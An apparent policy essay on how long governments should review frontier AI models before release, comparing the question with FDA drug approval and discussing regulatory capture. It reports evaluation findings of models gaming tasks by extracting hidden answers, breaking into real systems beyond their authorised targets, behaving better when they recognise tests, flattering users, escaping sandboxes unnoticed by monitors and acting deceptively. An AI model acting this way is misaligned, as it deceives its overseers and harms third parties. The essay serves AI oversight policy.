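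The regulator has most leverage before release, when the company still needs its permission. It should require the follow-up study to be under way by then, with patients enrolled and a completion date set. Lecanemab could move quickly from accelerated to full approval because its confirmatory trial had started well before the accelerated approval. The FDA now has the power to demand this, but the law leaves it to the agency to decide when.

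Withdrawal would be easier if provisional approval expired on a fixed date unless the company produced the promised results. A company in Makena's position would then lose sales by delaying, instead of gaining them. But a good drug could lose its approval because recruitment for its trial was slow, so officials would need the power to grant an extension, preferably once and with published reasons. Patients who were already doing well on the drug could keep taking it.

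An expiry date works only if the product can be withdrawn, and an AI model can't be withdrawn once its weights are public. An expiry date also can't undo harm that has already happened. The FDA could withdraw approval of Elevidys for the group of patients in which the two boys died, but it can't reverse the gene therapy in patients who have already received it.

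## What a review period can establish about an AI model

A drug reviewer receives an application after the human trials have finished, so cutting the review from ten months to eight leaves less time to think about the data but doesn't change the data. People who examine an AI model before release usually have to produce much of their evidence during the review, so they have to skip some tests if they get ten days instead of thirty.

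### Tests that take time to run

The nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its public launch. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. METR ran the model on a set of software tasks, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs or used forbidden shortcuts more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. With another month of access, METR could have done more runs, but it would still have had to decide how to count those in which the model cheated.

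Other tests depend more directly on time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways round a model's safety rules. The time its testers needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. If another generation improved as much, a seven-hour search would become 280 hours, or 35 working days for one tester. A review period that is long enough today could therefore become too short as safeguards improve.

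Suppose examiners take 20 days on average to find a flaw and have the same chance of finding it each day until they do. They would find it in 78% of 30-day reviews but only 39% of 10-day reviews. By contrast, a side effect that appeared in a drug trial is already in the application when the review begins, even if a hurried reviewer overlooks it.

When a review period is shortened, examiners can make up for some of the lost time with computing power. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, 1,000 test runs have only about a 10% chance of showing it, while 30,000 runs have about a 95% chance. Examiners can do many of these runs at the same time, although a person or another AI model still has to read the results. Drug companies can't speed up a trial of five-year survival this way, because they have to follow patients for five years.

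Examiners also can't run a test that nobody has thought of, however long the review period. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Examiners had reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol in June, before this test existed.

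Tests also become too easy as models improve. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so that test can no longer show how much better the next model is. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A drug reviewer can use the same measure of survival for decades, but an AI examiner may spend part of the 30 days building a harder test.

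### How long evaluators had, and on what terms

Outsiders seldom learn how long testers had with a model. The dates for GPT-5.6 give a rough idea. METR published its summary on 26 June, the day the limited preview began, so its work came earlier. CAISI tested the model during the 13-day preview. For Fable 5, Anthropic said only that outside testing took "weeks". Earlier agreements gave US government testers access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but did not provide for public reporting of the tests, as the Congressional Research Service noted.

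Examiners may be unable to run all their tests within the review period. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of its own tests acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it reported the incident in August and could resume most of its evaluations only around the start of October. A 30-day review that began in mid-August would have ended before AISI could run those tests. Ending such a review on schedule would leave the model partly untested at release, while extending it would delay the developer because of the examiner's accident. A second qualified laboratory that could take over the work would avoid both problems.

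Companies can also withdraw voluntary access, so an agency that depends on it can't promise the public that it will see the next model. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. But AISI did test a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, so the refusal was not permanent.

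The terms of access affect what evaluators can tell others. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary on GPT-5.6 Sol. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

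Evaluators could work inside the company all year instead of reviewing each model in a short window. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started getting "employee-like access". Evaluators who already know a developer's systems don't have to spend the first week of a review learning them, and they can look at a model before anyone sets a release date.

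This kind of access is harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. A drug company's trial data are also partly confidential, but the FDA sees them and has to defend its decision, whereas METR can't stop a release.

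### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a drug, whose chemistry is the same inside and outside a trial, an AI model may recognise a test from its wording or setting and behave better than it would with a real user.

In one test before release, AISI found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In December, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported this figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), along with a case in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

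A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and reject it, or accept it and act just as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 faked good behaviour. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring the effect, because they check the model's internals for signs that a belief about being tested shaped a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A regulator would need to know which way the choices changed and by how much, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that the company published little or nothing about this.

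A model that suspects it is in a simulation doesn't always behave better. In the AISI incident, an earlier model, Mythos 5, attempted an attack on real people after concluding, for invalid reasons, that they were part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in replays the model often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes nothing is real. I agree, and I think good behaviour from a model with such suspicions deserves much less weight.

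Suppose examiners initially see a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. If their test would expose the tendency 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. But if the model usually recognises the test and behaves well, so that the test exposes the tendency only 8% of the time, a clean result after a review of the same length lowers the chance only to about 19%.

A longer review doesn't by itself solve the problem of a model recognising that it is being tested. Ten more tests would help if each had a separate chance of fooling the model, but if the model recognises them all by the same clue, the tenth clean result adds little to the first. Extra time does help if examiners use it to build more realistic tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such attempt, in which the company tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment with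 traffic from its own programmers' use of Codex, its coding tool. Developers have far more of this usage data than governments do, so a rule that gave examiners access to it might help more than another two weeks of review.

Examiners have also relied on reading a model's reasoning to see why it behaved well, but this is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) draws on AISI's pre-release tests and concludes that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected. For instance, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only manage problems that would take the student up to about six minutes, according to 凤凰网.

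AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards off, refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in at most about one run in six. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still treats monitoring as a core approach to oversight, but these results make a clean record in a short review less reassuring than it would have been a year earlier.

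### Four models in seven weeks

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing company Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). If each of the four had needed a 30-day government review, examiners would have been reviewing an average of between two and three Google models at a time, in addition to any models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

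AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers research on more than 30 frontier systems over two years, or roughly one every three and a half weeks across all developers. Google alone released one about every 12 days in autumn 2025.

Not every release needs a full review. A developer may release one system in several sizes, or a new version that differs from the last only in price or speed. The FDA likewise doesn't require new trials when a company changes the colour of a pill. But someone has to check whether the change is small, and even a small change to software can matter.

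On 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began to roll it back three days later. According to OpenAI, the results of its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but the company's release checks didn't include a test for flattery. A government examiner using the same tests would probably have approved the update.

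In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model. If a government had approved GPT-6 Astra and let GPT-6.1 Astra through as a minor update, it would have cleared a model that OpenAI itself considered unfit for release.

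The case also supports developers' own testing. OpenAI had the model and its training records, faced no outside deadline, and released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But the company chose the standard and judged whether the model met it, and it could have decided the other way without consulting anyone. In such a case, outside examiners are most useful as a check on the developer, and for that they need the developer's test results as well as the model.

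A sensible rule would set different periods for different changes. A model trained from scratch would get the full review. For an update, the developer would rerun an agreed set of tests, and examiners would step in if a result got worse by more than a stated amount. A fixed set of tests misses whatever it doesn't include, as GPT-4o shows, so examiners should also be able to pick a few updates at random for a closer look.

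### Harm before any release

An experimental drug poses little danger to patients while it stays in the laboratory, but a developer can use a finished or half-finished AI model inside the company for months before public release. The model may write code and run experiments, often with access to the developer's own systems.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned in October that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during tests. In each case, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the outside company that built the test had mistakenly connected the test to the internet.

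One of the four cases involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found the other three cases but missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case of similar severity. A review at release would have come too late to prevent the January break-in, and examiners who relied on Anthropic's records would not have learned of it until August.

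The review period in Executive Order 14409 doesn't cover a developer's internal use of a model, because it depends on a planned release, and a developer may keep a model for itself. A longer review could even increase the risks from internal use if the developer used the model heavily while waiting.

The FDA's closest equivalent is the 30-day wait before a first human trial. A government could similarly require a developer to give notice, describe its safeguards, and wait a short time for objections before letting a new model act on its own inside the company. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike participants in a drug trial, the owners of the systems that Claude entered had not consented. Such a rule would also regulate research, and developers would have good reason to complain if officials delayed an experiment confined to an isolated computer, so I would limit it to models that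 can reach the internet or the developer's own security and training systems.

### Taking a model back

A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it can't recall published weights. A drug is harder to withdraw than a hosted model but easier than published weights. Its maker can stop shipping it in a day, but pharmacies and patients still have supplies, and a company that resists withdrawal may keep its drug on sale for years, as Makena's maker did.

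Quick withdrawal makes a shorter review easier to defend, but only if someone notices the fault quickly. OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update within days because millions of users could see the flattery. Nobody noticed the January break-in for seven months. If harm continues at a steady rate and takes seven months to find, switching off the model in an hour instead of a week prevents almost none of it. A government that relies on withdrawal should therefore use some of the resources it saves through shorter reviews to search the records of models in use.

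Switching off a model also leaves some harm in place. An attacker still knows about the software flaws that the model found, and faulty code that it wrote may stay in a company's products. Thieves may already have copied the weights from the developer's computers. *Certified Safe* treats a stolen model as equivalent to one that the thief trained, and cites the think tank RAND's conclusion that even large investments in security may not keep out the most capable states. A hosted model is therefore easy to recall only if its weights have not been stolen, and theft is a risk from the day training ends.

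A limited release can provide evidence that no test does, because real users try the model. American drug reviewers once got similar evidence from countries where a drug had already been on sale, often for a year or more. AI developers usually allow much less time before a wider release. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and planned to open it to paying users over the following days. A developer can notice in that time that a model flatters everyone, but would probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million tasks.

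### Two arguments from 2024

The main arguments about an FDA for AI are older than these events. Daniel Carpenter, who led the studies of drug deadlines, and Carson Ezell examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results, and argue that a simple copy of it would fit frontier AI badly for four reasons:

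- Officials would struggle to define the product they were licensing.
- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the possible harms.
- The risks can spread from one place to another.
- Many different parties build, adapt and use a model.

Carpenter and Ezell did not reject approval regulation outright. They thought that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI rules, could overcome some of these problems.

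The events of 2026 support most of the list. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a licensing agency would have had to decide whether to treat them as one product or two. A bad drug usually harms the patient who takes it, but the organisations that Claude broke into were not Anthropic's customers. An outside company had set up the faulty tests, so a licence for Anthropic alone would not have covered the mistake.

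*Certified Safe* is more hopeful. It bases its proposal mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft, and the process it proposes starts much earlier than a release review. A developer would need permission before training a model above a large threshold of computing power. To get it, the developer would have to provide a timeline, estimates of how the model's abilities would progress, and security measures that the regulator had verified. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check them. A model that passed would get a document setting out how the developer could deploy it and what monitoring was required afterward.

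This plan addresses the biggest weakness of a 30-day window by having the two sides design the tests before the clock starts. The final check would then be more like a drug review, in which most of the evidence is complete on the first day. Aviation is a useful comparison because examiners and manufacturers plan the tests together, but an AI model, unlike an aircraft, may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

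*Certified Safe* lists five difficulties, including developers that deploy a model internally without permission, requirements that are hard to state completely, and experiments that may not show what they are supposed to. It recommends that agencies and companies improve their tests before any approval system begins. It also lists several features of the industry that favour such a system, including the small number of models, which are few because each costs so much to train.

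Two years later, there are too many releases to rely on a small pool, and models' ability to recognize tests has made reliable experiments harder to design. *Trust but Verify* notes that some risks that were hypothetical when California passed its law in 2025 are now documented concerns, such as models finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. The US government has also shown that it can stop a release without a licensing agency. I think 2026 strengthened the case for examining frontier models, but it also gave us less reason to treat the end of a review period as proof that a model is safe.

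### Which drug findings carry over

| Finding from drugs | Carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Officials decide more cases just before a deadline | Strongly | It depends on penalties and work habits, which are much the same whatever the product |
| Release by default puts pressure on a reviewer who needs more time | Strongly | A developer gains from an unfinished review just as a drug company did in 1960 |
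| More staff allow faster reviews | Strongly, but without the FDA's numbers | AI tests also need skilled people, though computing power can replace some of their time |
| Companies finish follow-up studies late | Strongly | A developer also earns money while it waits, and may replace the model before the study ends |
| Companies can withdraw a product after a fault appears | Strongly for hosted models, not at all for published weights | A developer can switch off its own servers, but can't recall other people's copies |
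| Drugs approved near a deadline had more safety problems later | Weakly | Researchers dispute it even for drugs, and part of the suspected cause is hurried labelling |
| Use abroad reveals dangers before an American launch | Weakly | Limited previews of AI models last days or weeks, and the first users may not be typical |
| A review 10 months shorter went with about 12% more reports of serious reactions | Not at all as an estimate | The drug trials were already complete, while a shorter AI review also removes tests |
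| Half of new boxed warnings came more than 12 years after launch | Not at all | Developers replace models within months, and can search records of what the models did |
| Faster approval gained patients a certain number of life-years | Not at all | The figures depend on drug sales or patients' survival, and a model has no comparable measure of benefit |

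## Regulatory capture under clocks and under discretion

A fast approval is weak evidence by itself that a company has captured its regulator, because every developer wants a quick review and sometimes the public needs one too. People often call a regulator "captured" when they mean only that the company got what it wanted.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler set out the modern theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a government can do things for companies that companies can't do for themselves, such as keeping competitors out. A few large companies each gain a lot from a favourable rule, while its cost falls on millions of customers who each lose too little to organise against it. In one test, he found that American states in the early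 1930s tended to set stricter truck weight limits where railways had more to lose from road transport, and looser limits where farmers used more trucks.

Some definitions of capture are broad enough to include all successful lobbying. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms".

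*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a much higher standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture has to say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it, towards what the industry wanted. They also need evidence that the industry intended the change and did something that could plausibly have caused it. Capture in this sense can weaken a rule or turn it against competitors. It doesn't require bribery, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also points out.

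### Quick approval without capture

In *Protection without Capture* (2004), Carpenter argued that large or early companies can get quicker approval even from an agency that nobody has captured. In his model, the agency learns about a product during review, protects its reputation and responds to patients who want treatment.

Officials can decide sooner about a company with a long record because they start out less uncertain about it. In Carpenter and Grimmer's formula, uncertainty after t months is V(t) = 1/(1/s + t/σ²), where s is officials' initial uncertainty. If σ² is 4 and officials decide once V(t) falls to 0.3, an unknown company with s = 1 waits 9.3 months, while a familiar one with s = 0.5 waits only 5.3, even though officials apply the same standard to both.

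The first drug for a disease has a different advantage, because patients with no treatment press hard for its approval, while few people campaign for the fifth. In the earlier arithmetic, a reviewer accepts a probability of harm up to W/H, where W is the burden of continuing the review and H is the damage to the agency if the drug proves harmful. If H is 100, and W is 5 for the first drug and 2 for the fifth, the reviewer will accept a 5% risk from the first but only 2% from the fifth. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter et al., 2010) found that later entrants did wait longer at the FDA.

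Examiners who had tested five OpenAI models would probably finish the sixth sooner than a start-up's first, because they would already be familiar with OpenAI's models. Reviews would therefore be shorter for large developers even if no official favored them. This would still put the start-up at a disadvantage, which a fixed review period would partly reduce.

### Fees, jobs and experience at the FDA

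Drug regulators depend heavily on the companies they regulate for funding. In a 2022 investigation for the *BMJ*, Maryanne Demasi put industry's share of funding at 65% for the FDA's work on human drugs, 89% for the European Medicines Agency and 96% for Australia's regulator.

A statutory formula sets the FDA's total fee revenue and the agency divides the bill among drug companies, so it doesn't earn more by approving one more drug. The industry has more leverage when the fee law comes up for renewal every five years, because the agency then negotiates its review goals with the companies that pay. Companies openly bargain for speed, so anyone alleging capture can easily show that they meant to influence the agency and acted on it. It is harder to show that the result went against the public interest, since faster reviews may well have done patients more good than harm.

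Reviewers also go to work for the industry. In a 2016 *BMJ* study, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood-disease drugs. (Prasad later became the FDA official behind many of the national priority vouchers.) Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 (58%) went on to work or consult for drug companies. This doesn't show that any of the 15 went easy on a future employer, since companies value people who know how a review works, and demanding reviewers know this too. Still, a reviewer who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid antagonising companies, and opening one application a month before another is a favour that outsiders would hardly notice. AI examiners may face a stronger temptation, because developers want their skills and can pay far more than a government.

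The evidence that experience itself speeds approval is less direct. Breakthrough designation saved more development time for less experienced companies, which suggests that experienced companies already knew what the FDA wanted. They may also submit better applications. Either advantage could make reviews faster without favouritism.

### One campaign or many

Suppose releasing a model one day earlier is worth $2 million to its developer, and the industry releases ten covered models a year. If lobbyists get a fixed review period cut from 90 days to 30, each release gains $120 million and the industry gains $1.2 billion a year. That gives developers a strong reason to fight over the length of the period, and a badly chosen period applies to every model until someone changes it. But the developer that pays for the campaign shares the gain with its competitors, and the campaign produces one visible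 change that opponents can attack.

Under discretionary review, a developer that persuades officials to take 20 days instead of 30 gains $20 million on one release and shares none of it. Every developer can try this with each new model, so officials face ten private requests a year instead of one public campaign. An outsider who sees a 20-day review can't easily tell whether it was short because the model was simple or because the developer persuaded officials to hurry.

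A fixed period removes these requests only if the rest of the rule is fixed too. Otherwise companies can lobby over which models the rule covers, when the clock starts and what justifies an extension. The FDA's timetable has all these complications, but federal law requires the agency to publish minutes of its negotiations with the industry.

### How AI companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academic research and nine the management of information. Influence through a company's status and through the media came up in seven interviews each. The experts worried mainly that capture would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation, or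 rules that favoured some goals too much. The interviews show what informed people believe but can't establish how often the influence changed a decision.

Newer work describes an industry with more money in politics and officials who need its help. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) reports that lobbyist activity on AI grew by 265% in three years. Software and services companies had 1,448 lobbyists working on AI in 2025, 30% of the total. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Debatable* in April that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all turned to political spending to influence AI rules. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know much more about it than officials do. Officials who realise they don't know enough ask experts, who often work for the companies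 concerned.

Pressure can also come from industries that AI threatens. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* names health care, finance, law, the media and education among them. A profession that expected to lose work to a new model would have reason to ask for a longer review, and officials with discretion could grant one case by case.

### Who cut the 90 days

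The May draft of Executive Order 14409 would have let developers voluntarily give the government a model up to 90 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured it, so the industry was not united against the longer window.

Trump called off the signing on 21 May. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and the venture capitalist David Sacks, a Trump adviser, had spoken with the president between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor's sources said the three had persuaded the White House to stop the order, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk denied this, writing that "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign", and Meta also said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump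 afterwards, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. An Axios source gave a simpler explanation than lobbying or Trump's stated worry about China, saying that Trump "just hates regulation".

The evidence on the length of the review period is better, though it still comes from anonymous sources. The lobbying firm BGR Group wrote that some industry officials had pushed to cut the 90 days to 14, and The Standard credited The Information and other media with a similar report. Neither account named a company. *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that a source told Axios that Sacks secured the 30-day window. If the industry's demand was 14 days, it got 60 of the 76 days it wanted removed.

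The same source credited Sacks with keeping the framework voluntary, and Axios reported that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the clause against mandatory licensing. But the May draft was already voluntary and had a similar clause, so they may have mostly preserved existing terms. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result a "minor win" for industry and said Sacks had "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway."

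By Carpenter and Moss's test, the lobbying is well reported but capture is unproven. Some companies asked for a shorter window, and the window got shorter, but it remains unproven that 90 days would have served the public better. Examiners could have used the time for more tests, but under the signed order hospitals and other defenders may have to wait for access until the government's period ends. People in the industry also worried that a 90-day window might stop developers from sharing models with allied governments that wanted to run their own safety tests. Sacks was also advising the president, so the policy may reflect what the administration already believed.

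### A framework that large developers helped to edit

The companies had a more direct role in the framework that implements the order. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft before the August deadline, Axios reported. Industry sent back marked-up changes. When officials presented the final text to invited companies in early August, they didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, according to Axios, so the companies were relying largely on memory.

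*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies at the meeting. A month later, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their conversations. Both accounts can be true, since a few small companies may have attended while most did not.

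*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) is about how outsiders bring evidence to a regulator. Public comments are one way, but the White House published no draft of the framework to comment on. Without a draft, a start-up can't plan for the review, and companies that weren't briefed may not volunteer for one, as people in the industry told Semafor.

Axios reported that the framework applies only to closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, and it defines neither of those terms. One source summarised the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The framework excludes open models and expressly places no restrictions on them once they are public. So a developer that intends to publish its model's weights avoids the review, even though officials can never recall the weights after publication.

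Some open-model developers expect the exclusion to save them trouble. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem "government-approved", according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The exclusion is at least close to what part of the industry wanted. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, described Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as opponents of early restrictions on open models. Axios reported that Nvidia staff attended the August meetings and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. There is no public account of what Huang asked for, or of whether the draft already excluded open models by then.

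Closed developers have another reason to want short reviews. The framework limits their own employees' access to a model while the government examines it, so each extra day may delay research as well as sales.

In September, 28 organisations from left and right warned in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that showing the framework only to the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. They accepted that officials might have to withhold parts of the text. Their warning about this risk is reasonable, but showing that capture has happened would require the draft, the companies' changes and the final version. According to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026), two Democratic senators asked the administration in October about industry influence on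 the framework.

### Who gets a model early

De Mooy put the number of organisations with early access at roughly 100 in August, with no published criteria for choosing them. De Mooy thinks this list may be the most consequential part of the process and calls it industrial policy without accountability.

Six weeks of early access to a model lets a security company find flaws, fix its clients' systems and sell that service while its competitors wait. Under the order, the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, so a company could seek early access from either of them. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical political example, in which officials secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

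A fixed 30-day review doesn't prevent any of this, because the limit applies to the government's own access, while the choice of partners and the length of their head start remain discretionary.

### When politicians steer the industry

Capture means that companies steer the government. Officials can also abuse their discretion in a different way, by using a review to reward or punish companies. The national priority vouchers for drugs, some of which coincided with price agreements, raised this second concern.

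Anthropic's disputes with the administration are the main example in AI. The company was already fighting the Defense Department in court when Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the Pentagon case, appeals judge Karen Henderson called the department's conduct "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Judge Gregory Katsas was more critical of Anthropic, pointing out that its usage policies had to cover models that would be totally different in three months. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether the export controls reflected safety concerns or an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked.

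Anthropic's own tests offer some support for the second explanation, revenge, since other companies' models could find the same flaws and stayed on sale. But the Commerce Department may have had evidence it didn't publish. Two weeks later, officials also asked OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, to limit GPT-5.6. And the White House had begun to repair relations with Anthropic while the Pentagon continued its dispute, according to another issue of Axios' *AI+ Government*. The administration therefore did not act from a single motive throughout. The known facts fit a real but badly handled security concern at least as well as they fit revenge.

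Remedies for regulatory capture can conflict with remedies for political control. Career examiners with secure jobs can resist a White House that wants to punish a developer, but they may depend on developers for information and later employment. Political appointees can overrule examiners who have grown too close to the industry, but they can also help a donor. Giving either group complete control over timing would therefore be a mistake.

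### Why the framework is secret

The administration has given almost no public reasons for its secrecy. It declined to comment to Axios and didn't answer Semafor's question about its reasons. The closest it came to an explanation was when an official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily share a document widely just because it was unclassified.

Parts of the framework may deserve to stay secret. The order required the framework to cover cybersecurity and insider risk while the government holds a model, and a detailed account of how officials store the weights could help a thief. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Neither concern justifies hiding procedural rules, such as how a company becomes a trusted partner.

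### Which safeguards would help

Published criteria would make it harder for officials to invent a reason for treating one developer differently. But if a threshold is precise, developers can aim to stay just below it. De Mooy notes that a developer can plan its training to stay under a limit on computing power, then improve the model with methods that need less computing power. Officials could publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review but keep the exact tests secret, and they could be required to update the criteria.

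Written reasons would help most when officials extend a review or restrict a model. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fault the developer can repair and from a capability too dangerous to release. They wanted consistent treatment for developers with comparable models, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They also asked how officials record the changes they demand from developers, including informal demands backed by the prospect of export controls. This record matters because when a developer gives in to a phone call, there is no formal decision to examine. Written reasons can be boilerplate, though, so officials should have to name the test result or legal power they relied on.

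A public log of start dates, extensions and outcomes is probably the least burdensome safeguard. De Mooy proposes one for waivers and extensions granted when officials fail to report. Extending it to every review would let outsiders compare developers, but they would need to interpret differences carefully. If two developers each had five models reviewed, and review times typically varied by about 10 days either way, a gap of up to about 12 days between their averages could be chance. A larger gap could have the innocent explanation that Carpenter proposed in 2004. The log would be more useful for finding individual cases to investigate, such as a review that officials extended three times without a new test result.

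An appeal protects a developer from a hostile official only if it is decided quickly. Winning after four months is little use to a company if competitors have overtaken its model by then, so the appeal should have its own short deadline. The senators also asked for notice and a chance to submit technical evidence. They wanted standards for emergency action as well, since officials may have to restrict a model before they hear from the developer.

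Appeals also make capture a little easier. A developer can challenge a refusal, but the people a carelessly approved model might harm don't know there is anything to challenge. An official who wants to avoid an appeal will therefore tend to approve. To correct this, Congress could let an inspector general reopen approvals as well as refusals, and require officials to log every contact with a developer while its model is under review.

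## How competition between developers and countries changes the choice

Suppose developer A finishes a model on day 0 and developer B finishes one on day 20. If both have to wait 30 days, A releases on day 30 and B on day 50, so A keeps its lead. If A waits 30 days but officials clear B in 5, B releases on day 25, five days before A.

A now has a strong reason to ask for five days too. If officials agree, A releases on day 5 and B on day 25. A is 20 days ahead again, as it was under the common 30-day wait, but examiners have had only five days with each model. Both developers might have preferred the longer reviews, since a disaster with one company's model would hurt the whole industry, but waiting alone would have put either one at a disadvantage.

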